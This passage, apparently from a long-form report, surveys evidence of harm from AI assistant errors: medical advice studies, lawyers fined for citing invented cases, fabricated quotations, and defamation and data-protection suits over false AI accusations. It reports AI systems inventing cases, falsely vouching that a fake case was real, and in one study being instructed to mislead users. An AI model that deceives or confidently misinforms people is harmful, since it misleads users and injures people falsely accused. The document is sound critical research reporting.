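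Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. A cropped screenshot can hide a caveat. Google had made the same comparison with snippets in 2024, after the advice about glue and rocks.

Within days, Google removed some of the AI health summaries. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) describes false information about liver function tests that could have left people with serious liver disease thinking they were healthy. Gregory's later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses the company of playing down its warnings that medical answers may be wrong.

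The investigation relied on experts who read the answers rather than patients who followed them. It gives good reason to think the overviews were dangerous, but it can't show how many people believed them and changed what they ate or put off seeing a doctor.

### Good answers, poor decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do with medical answers. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical cases to imagine as their own. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

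The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most did two cases, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, without a participant in between.

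| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of their responses, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in identifying the right course of action, which matters more to a patient's health. About 43% of all responses on this question were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

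Most of the relevant information was lost either when participants described their symptoms or when they chose among the models' suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

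The models made errors of their own. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can quickly kill. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

The participants weren't ill, and they were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone with a severe headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The cases also covered common conditions, which people can often recognise or look up without AI. The experiment shows that these models didn't help participants with these ten cases, but it doesn't show that the models injure patients.

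### Would current models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now several generations old. Newer models would probably be better at choosing a course of action, where the old ones had plenty of room to improve. But the old models could already name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the full case, so more medical knowledge alone would do little to close the gap between what the models could identify and what people identified with their help.

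Having the assistant ask the questions may help more. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. The other four interviewed the user about their symptoms before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. On average, these four were about 28% more accurate at including the diagnosis that the user later reported getting from a health professional.

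The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. However, the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, and the "correct" diagnosis was whatever the user reported. The study also didn't measure whether people got the right care afterward. It still supports Bean and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary people don't know which symptoms to mention.

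Evidence from real conversations is less encouraging. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the complete chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. The median rating for a conversation was 6, so most were fairly safe. But in each country, between 21% and 26% of conversations contained at least one reply rated 3 or below, which the researchers count as high risk.

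The share was even higher when Gemini was also given what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations that had looked safe were then rated unsafe for that user. Ratings of exercise advice changed the most, since heavy lifting is harmless for most people but not for someone recovering from surgery.

The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The share could rise even if newer models answered the same questions no worse, because people may bring more serious problems to a model they trust more. Each conversation also gets the rating of its riskiest reply, so longer conversations have more chances to count as high risk. A language model rated the risk, and the researchers don't claim to have measured injuries.

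Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a structured test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format can produce some of the failures the test records. An assistant may make a different recommendation when a user types freely than when a tester makes it choose from a fixed list. Only a new experiment like the one at Oxford, with current models and real users, could show how much has improved.

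### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In the best-known legal case, Roberto Mata sued Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In 2023, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it supplied several that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca did not check the filing that cited the cases before signing it.

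Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could find the cases. Castel fined the plaintiff's two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He was angry that the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them, but he did not object to the use of AI as such.

*Mata v. Avianca* was widely reported, yet lawyers have continued to make the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material made up by AI. It had about 120 entries in May 2025, more than 500 by that November and more than 1,000 in the first half of 2026. Many involve people who were representing themselves. The database omits fabrications that no one noticed and many that lawyers withdrew before a judge ruled on them.

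Most penalties are modest. Courts commonly issue a warning, strike out the filing, order the offender to pay the other side's costs or impose a fine of up to several thousand dollars. Some also refer the lawyer to a professional regulator. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

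### A government report, a reading list and a book about truth

Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The government said that the recommendations had not changed.

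In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though most of the authors were real. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile the list for King Features, which sells ready-made supplements to newspapers. He had not checked it, and nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom had reviewed it. The worst consequence for readers was probably a wasted trip to a bookshop, but King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

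Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Within days, the New York Times found quotations in it that were false or misattributed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher complained that an invented quotation made her sound humourless and stiff. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said another misrepresented her views on emotion. Rosenbaum confirmed that AI had produced the errors and promised to correct future editions.

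He had marked the claims that came from chatbots and sent them to a fact-checker. But fact-checkers are used to writers who copy quotations word for word, so they may check the claims around a quotation more closely than the quotation itself. Checking a quotation requires the original recording or text.

### Why the person who signs gets the blame

In each of these cases, the public or a court held a person or an organisation responsible for work that an assistant had partly produced. American lawyers bear this responsibility under a formal rule. A lawyer who signs a document for a federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. LoDuca had trusted a colleague's research, but he shared the fine because he had signed the document.

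This rule is also practical, because a judge reading a brief can't see the AI conversation behind it and relies on the lawyer to have checked the cases. The lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in a couple of minutes. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to check, and their opponents and the court would have to do it instead. The same reasoning applies to a consultant whose client is paying for expertise, or an author whose readers can't tell which quotations came from an interview.

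The companies that make assistants contribute to these errors, and their advertising can make checking seem less necessary. Rosenbaum first took "full responsibility", but he later told The Atlantic that the chatbots had "fucked up the book". He and the companies can both be at fault. But the companies can point to the warnings beneath the message box to argue that a professional knew the risk, and by 2026 few lawyers or authors could plausibly say they had never heard of invented citations.

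This reasoning doesn't apply well to ordinary users. The man who ate bromide hadn't promised anyone that he would check his information, and he had no legal database to look it up in. He was also the only person who got hurt. His doctors thought that a medical expert, unlike ChatGPT, would have been unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

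A harm is proven when records show both the loss and the answer that led to it. A harm is plausible when an answer could have hurt someone who followed it, but nobody has connected the answer to a victim. A near miss is an error that someone caught before it did damage.

| Case | Known loss | Evidence that an assistant's answer led to it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Lawyers fined | The lawyers admitted using ChatGPT | Proven |
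| Deloitte's review | Part of a fee repaid | Deloitte disclosed its use of AI | Proven for Deloitte, plausible for welfare recipients |
| Bromide poisoning | Three weeks in hospital | The patient's own account, but no chat log | Proven injury, plausible cause |
| AI Overviews on cancer and liver tests | None traced | The answers themselves | Plausible |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Law firms had to pay costs | The lawyers admitted using AI | Near miss for the ruling, proven for the firms |

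In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge appointed to decide a dispute over evidence found a brief persuasive, looked up the decisions it cited and discovered that some did not exist. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order, and he made the law firms responsible pay about $31,000. If he hadn't checked, the opposing party could have lost the dispute because of an invented precedent.

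In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge signed an order that relied on nonexistent court decisions, and the wife had to appeal to have it set aside. The appeal court suspected that AI had invented the decisions but couldn't confirm it. Like people whom an assistant falsely describes as criminals, the wife had not relied on an assistant herself.

Bad advice about money mostly belongs in the plausible category. ChatGPT and Copilot gave Which? wrong ISA advice, for example, but no real savings were at stake. People who lose money this way may never find out why, or may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

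### When chatbots leave people better informed

A list of injuries and fines can't show whether people are worse off for using assistants, because it leaves out everyone who got a right answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied the overall effect on political knowledge. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again.

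The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral and 563 to use a search engine. Both groups became better informed about the topics they researched. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search group.

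The difference between chatbots and search was too small to show that either was better. It was estimated at 0.02, compared with 0.26 for the effect of researching a topic. The plausible range for the difference, −0.09 to 0.13, extends beyond the ±0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The study therefore rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots, but not a small difference in either direction.

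In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers tried to make GPT-4o misleading by instructing it either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a view chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned, compared with GPT-4o under its normal instructions. This is surprising because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers told to lie won over most of their listeners. But GPT-4o was not told to defend a particular false answer, and people were researching well-known topics for which it had plenty of accurate text to draw on.

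The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that the study covered one country, a handful of models and short sessions, and that new models may behave differently. Participants also knew they were doing research, so they may have been more careful than someone glancing at a search summary. The results concern average beliefs, so they could miss cases where an assistant leaves most people slightly better informed but badly misleads a few. Such cases matter more for a drug dose than for opinions about immigration.

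There is also some evidence of benefits in health. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults on Google's health app. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment were more likely to feel ready and confident about what to ask than those who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because both groups used a chatbot, the trial can't show how either compares with writing a list of questions on paper.

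### What would show net harm?

To find out whether assistants do more harm than good, researchers would need to compare what happens to people who have an assistant with what happens to similar people who don't. Bean and colleagues did this for written cases and Luettgau and colleagues for political beliefs. For health, a better study would randomly encourage some people to take their medical questions to an assistant and leave others to their usual sources. It would follow both groups for months, using medical records to count missed emergencies and wrong doses, as well as illnesses caught early and unnecessary appointments avoided.

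The result would depend on what the second group has instead. An assistant that is right 80% of the time may be a poor substitute for a good doctor nearby, but it could on balance help someone who has no clinic within reach and might otherwise guess or rely on a relative's advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose their four countries partly because access to clinicians is limited there. Their figure of about one conversation in five can't by itself show whether assistants help these users on balance, because nobody knows how risky their other sources of advice would have been.

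Rare injuries are especially hard to detect. Suppose one person in 10,000 comes to serious harm when using ordinary sources, and two in 10,000 do when using an assistant. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than took part in any of these experiments. Yet if 100 million people used the assistant, that difference would mean 10,000 extra injuries.

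Harm on that scale could easily go unnoticed. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when AI advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's systems, the user has no channel to report it and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Doctors who suspect a drug reaction can report it to a regulator, which can look for a pattern across thousands of patients. The doctors who treated the man with bromism could only publish a case report and try his question on ChatGPT themselves.

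Companies could give approved researchers access to records of health conversations, but users can also supply the records themselves. The participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study exported their own chat histories, and software on their computers removed names and email addresses before uploading. If some participants also agreed to share their medical records, researchers could see which advice they followed and what happened to them afterwards.

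## Is a company liable when its assistant defames someone?

A person whom an assistant falsely describes as a criminal may never have used it. Unlike the passenger Air Canada's chatbot misinformed, they have no dealings with the company and didn't choose to trust the answer, so their usual remedy is a defamation claim. A Munich court has ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. In the United States, OpenAI has won one defamation case without a trial and Google has failed to get another dismissed, but neither ruling awarded damages.

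### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The claimant must show that the statement refers to them, that the defendant communicated it to at least one other person (lawyers call this publication) and, in American law, that the defendant was at fault. Some American states also require evidence of harm, while others presume it when the accusation is serious enough.

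The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this doesn't require ill will. The US Supreme Court set this rule in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, and the proof has to be clear and convincing.

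These rules are hard to apply to AI answers. A plaintiff can often show that an answer is false, but publication is harder to prove because most conversations are private and the same question can get different answers. Someone who asks an assistant about themselves and gets a false accusation has not shown that anyone else received it.

Fault is even harder to establish, because it depends legally on what some person knew or should have done. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a reporter wrote it and an editor could have stopped it. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a reply before the user does. The company knows that its model will sometimes make false accusations, but not which ones or about whom.

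### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI.

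In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three independent reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets them out with quotations from her order.

The first was that the reply had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. ChatGPT had also warned him repeatedly. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, the warnings appeared in the terms of use and in the output itself, which also contained contradictions. Cason separately found that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

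Walters also failed to prove fault. For negligence, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would hallucinate, but Cason rejected this because it would make the company liable however careful it was. She also found that Walters was a public figure, with an audience he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his programme, and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

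Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, which also ruled out presumed damages. He couldn't get punitive damages because Georgia requires a retraction request, and he never made one.

Any one of these reasons would have been enough, so the case gives little indication of how a stronger claim would fare. Riehl was close to the worst possible reader for Walters's claim, because he knew the organisation, had reason to doubt the answer and told the court that he had doubted it. A homeowner who asks an assistant about a local builder has none of that knowledge and might respond to a false accusation by hiring someone else.

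The reasoning about disclaimers could apply far beyond Riehl. Eric Goldman's blog notes that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits are pointless, because every large assistant has them. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in the result because it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. But a company can display a warning without making its answers any more accurate, and the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to think that users act on them. The blog also notes that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard it has to meet.

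### Why Google has to answer Starbuck's claim

Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist whose complaints Senator Blackburn raised at the 2025 hearing, sued Google in Delaware that October. He listed 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and involvement in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says the tools fabricated all the statements and the sources they cited. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

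On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case. The opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), decides only that Starbuck has alleged enough to continue. At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour. Delaware's threshold is also unusually low. The claim only has to be "reasonably conceivable", which is closer to possible than to plausible, the federal standard.

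Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he says routinely produces falsehoods. Judge Adams answered that dismissing the number would mean assuming, in Google's favour, that the output was false, when it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users and had counted them correctly.

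The number is probably another hallucination, since a chatbot does not normally have access to a log of everyone else's conversations and can easily generate a precise figure without one. To show publication, Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements, and that two people approached him in 2025 after reading false claims about him. He has not named these two people, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying them would probably be a problem later.

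Google relied on *Walters* to argue that no reasonable reader would have believed the statements. Adams replied that Cason had decided that question after both sides had gathered evidence, which neither side had yet done here. Delaware law also differs in that a claimant has to show only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, so a reader like Riehl who didn't believe it would not defeat the claim.

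Google asked the court to take notice of its disclaimers, which Starbuck's complaint did not mention. Adams declined because the court did not know what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. These are good questions to ask about any disclaimer. Google may still win on this point, but it will need evidence about actual readers.

Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure, so he also had to allege actual malice. One of his arguments again relies on the AI, which he says confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule out, without evidence, that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies this theory as what is new about the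 case. The alleged confession is weak evidence, since models readily produce false explanations of how they work and the wording of a question can prompt a confession.

Starbuck's argument from prior notice is much stronger. In December 2023, he complained on X about false statements by Bard, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. Two months later, she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both. All 22 statements came after these notices.

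A company that already knows its model makes mistakes can learn from a notice that the model has said something false about a particular person. Walters had no evidence of such specific knowledge. Starbuck did give notice, but nobody has shown the court what his notices said. Adams reasoned that they might have listed the same accusations, and that the people responsible for the AI's output might have received them and done nothing although they could have acted. Starbuck will have to prove all of this, because the law requires him to show actual malice in the individuals responsible, not just in Google as an organisation.

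Google's last argument, on damages, was that the court should apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts don't presume harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of fearing an attack on his family was enough even under that law, because it accepts emotional distress as an injury.

Adams did not find that Google defamed Starbuck, or even that an AI's output can be defamatory. Google assumed for the purposes of this motion that it can be, and Adams wrote in a footnote that the opinion takes no position on whether such claims are viable. *Starbuck* therefore doesn't contradict *Walters*, in which the judge reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient, because Adams was deciding whether Starbuck could seek evidence.

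### Cases with a clearer loss

Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, after its assistant falsely linked him to the Capitol riot. The two sides settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. No court ruled on the claim, so the case shows only that Meta preferred settling to fighting the lawsuit.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a claim that lacks several of the weaknesses in Walters' case. In a lawsuit filed in March 2025, the company alleges that Google's AI Overviews said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars after seeing the statement, and it is seeking more than $100 million in total. In late 2025 the case was still pending, and no court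 had ruled on whether Google was liable.

If customers testify that they read the overview, believed it and cancelled, Wolf River will have evidence of publication, belief and loss. Its main difficulty may be showing how much of its lost business the overview caused. It will also have to prove fault, though negligence may be enough if the court treats it as a private party.

In a newer federal case in Illinois, James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, saying that false statements had continued until at least late September, long after he told Google about them.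 One of them, from June, placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. That description fits Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so Google's software may have combined information about the two men.

Google had argued in the same case that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews convey facts, because of its disclaimers, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with Google's slogan for AI Overviews, "Let Google do the searching for you".

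### The Munich ruling on Google's own words

German law gave two Munich publishers a more direct route. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the name of their online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the business of subscription traps, repeated demands for payment and frequent name changes. The software had confused the publishers with other companies, and the law firm's warning it cited as a source was about someone else.

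The publishers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, the regional court granted an injunction in LG München I (2026), with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land (2026) has published an English translation.

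German courts usually treat a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of their rights. This is because it can't investigate every page it links to, and the internet would be almost unusable without search engines. The Munich judges decided that this protection did not apply to an AI Overview. Google's software had summarised the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice on what customers should do. Above all, the overview made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

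The judges added that people don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. They also noted that the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, since those pages didn't make the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, as under the ordinary rule, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some work to disprove.

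Google argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users may be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview was complete in itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges also observed that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

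This seems the better answer for search summaries. Careful users could check the sources inside them, but people rarely click on those sources, which weakens any argument that relies on checking. The case for disclaimers is stronger when someone like Riehl has seen repeated warnings in a chat and has his own reasons to doubt the output.

By the time of the judgment, the original overview no longer appeared, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court still issued the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

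The judges refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. Google had to provide evidence that the more damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

This was a preliminary ruling by a regional court and awarded no damages. An injunction of this kind doesn't require fault, so the publishers didn't have to show that Google was careless or acted with actual malice. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google plans to appeal. Google says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general,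 but The Decoder notes that the company didn't explain how it distinguishes the two.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named cheaper imitations of its scents. The court held that users would see the overviews as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. Each statement linked to a matching search result, and Google doesn't sell perfume. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two rulings in *KI Flash* (2026) and thinks they are compatible, since only the Munich overview went well beyond its sources.

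The distinction gives Google a reason to keep its summaries close to the cited pages. But it may not protect a company that faithfully summarises a false page. The Munich judges held Google responsible even for claims that might have come from customer reviews, because it had put them in its own words.

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result for Grok in September 2025. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The court issued an interim injunction against xAI and treated the statement as the company's own because it appeared on Grok's account. Publication was easy to show because Grok's reply was public.

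### The data protection route

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had committed no crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb helped him complain to Norway's data protection authority.

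A defamation claim would have been difficult for Holmen because he was the one who received the answer. The complaint relies instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for wrong data to be corrected or erased. Holmen therefore doesn't need to find someone else who read the story or prove that it harmed him.

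Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust its model and pay a fine. It also argued that a disclaimer can't cancel the duty to be accurate. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

That objection raises a technical difficulty because a language model, unlike a database, may have no stored sentence about Holmen that someone can correct. It could have generated the story of the crime from general patterns and combined it with a few details that happened to be right. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not itself store personal data, although its output can contain them. On that view, OpenAI could comply by controlling what ChatGPT writes about Holmen, without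 retraining the model.

Companies can't use the GDPR because, as the Munich court pointed out, it protects only natural persons. The publishers therefore had to rely on German civil law.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

American websites have a defence that could end many of these cases early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post.

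The dispute is about whether an assistant's answer comes from "another" provider. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Google didn't write the pages its software summarises, and OpenAI didn't write most of ChatGPT's training text. Supporters of immunity argue that a model only rearranges other people's material at a user's request, much as a search engine does.

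Companies can point to a 2016 case. A Google search for Colin O'Kroley's name produced an extract with the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The extract had run together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, and only the second was about him. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because the words came from someone else's page and automatically shortening them didn't make Google their author.

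An invented accusation is different because no other provider supplied it. The claim that Walters had embezzled money did not appear on any web page, so ChatGPT's developer seems to be the only party that could have created it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though a remark at a hearing has no legal force.

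The hardest cases lie between O'Kroley's and Walters'. An assistant that quotes a defamatory blog post word for word has a good claim to protection under Section 230. One that paraphrases the post has a weaker claim, and one that combines two accurate pages into a false accusation has arguably created new content. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*, and Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, so neither ruling settles the question.

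### Would strict liability make answers more accurate?

Walters' argument about the release of ChatGPT amounted to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Cason rejected the argument, and Benesch, an American law firm, concludes that courts seem unwilling to impose strict liability at this stage of the technology.

There is still a reasonable case for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done, but the developer has nearly all the information about how its model works. Walters lost on this point because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Strict liability would remove the need for that evidence and leave the company to find the cheapest way to prevent errors.

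Suppose a company could check every accusation of a crime against its sources before showing it, at a cost of $5 million a year. This would prevent 200 false accusations, each doing $50,000 of damage. If the company had to pay for all $10 million of that damage, it would save money by introducing the check. Under a negligence rule, it might not introduce the check unless claimants could prove that a careful company would have done so.

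Strict liability gives a company less reason to prevent defamation when few victims sue. In the same example, if only one victim in ten discovers the accusation and sues, the company expects to pay $1 million, and the check no longer saves it money. Courts could compensate by awarding more to those who do sue, but larger awards would also attract weak claims like Walters'.

The easiest precaution may be for assistants to say less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects liability to make AI search more cautious, so that it stops naming businesses it can't clearly identify. That would have protected the Munich publishers, but it would also leave out honest firms with common names. In late 2024, for example, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had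 threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Blocking his name protected him from that error, but it also blocked true statements about him and other people with the same name.

A rule that makes companies pay for false accusations without rewarding them for true ones will tend to suppress both, and users would bear most of the loss when true ones are suppressed. Someone about to hire a builder with a real fraud conviction benefits from a warning, but the company earns little from giving such warnings and risks a lawsuit if one is wrong.

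The size of this effect is unclear. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The court's order also imposes a much lighter burden than strict liability for damages would. Google has to stop making certain claims about two companies, and it pays a fine only if it doesn't comply.

Requiring a company to act only after someone complains could avoid some of the burden. The Munich judges considered requiring Google to check an overview only after someone had challenged it, but didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Starbuck and Keene also say that they warned Google before many of the statements they are suing over. After a complaint, a company knows which claim to check and can no longer argue that it has billions of answers to monitor. But blocking one false sentence may not stop a reworded version, and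 the rule doesn't help a job applicant who never learns that an employer looked them up and read, falsely, that they had been to prison.

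## Is a company bound by what its chatbot tells a customer?

A business can owe a customer money because of something its own chatbot wrote, even if nobody at the business approved the words. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger on this basis in 2024. In 2025, a Chinese court dismissed a claim against the maker of a general assistant after the assistant promised a user 100,000 yuan. The tribunal and the court applied different law, but much of the difference in outcome comes from the kind of chatbot involved.

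### Air Canada's refund rule

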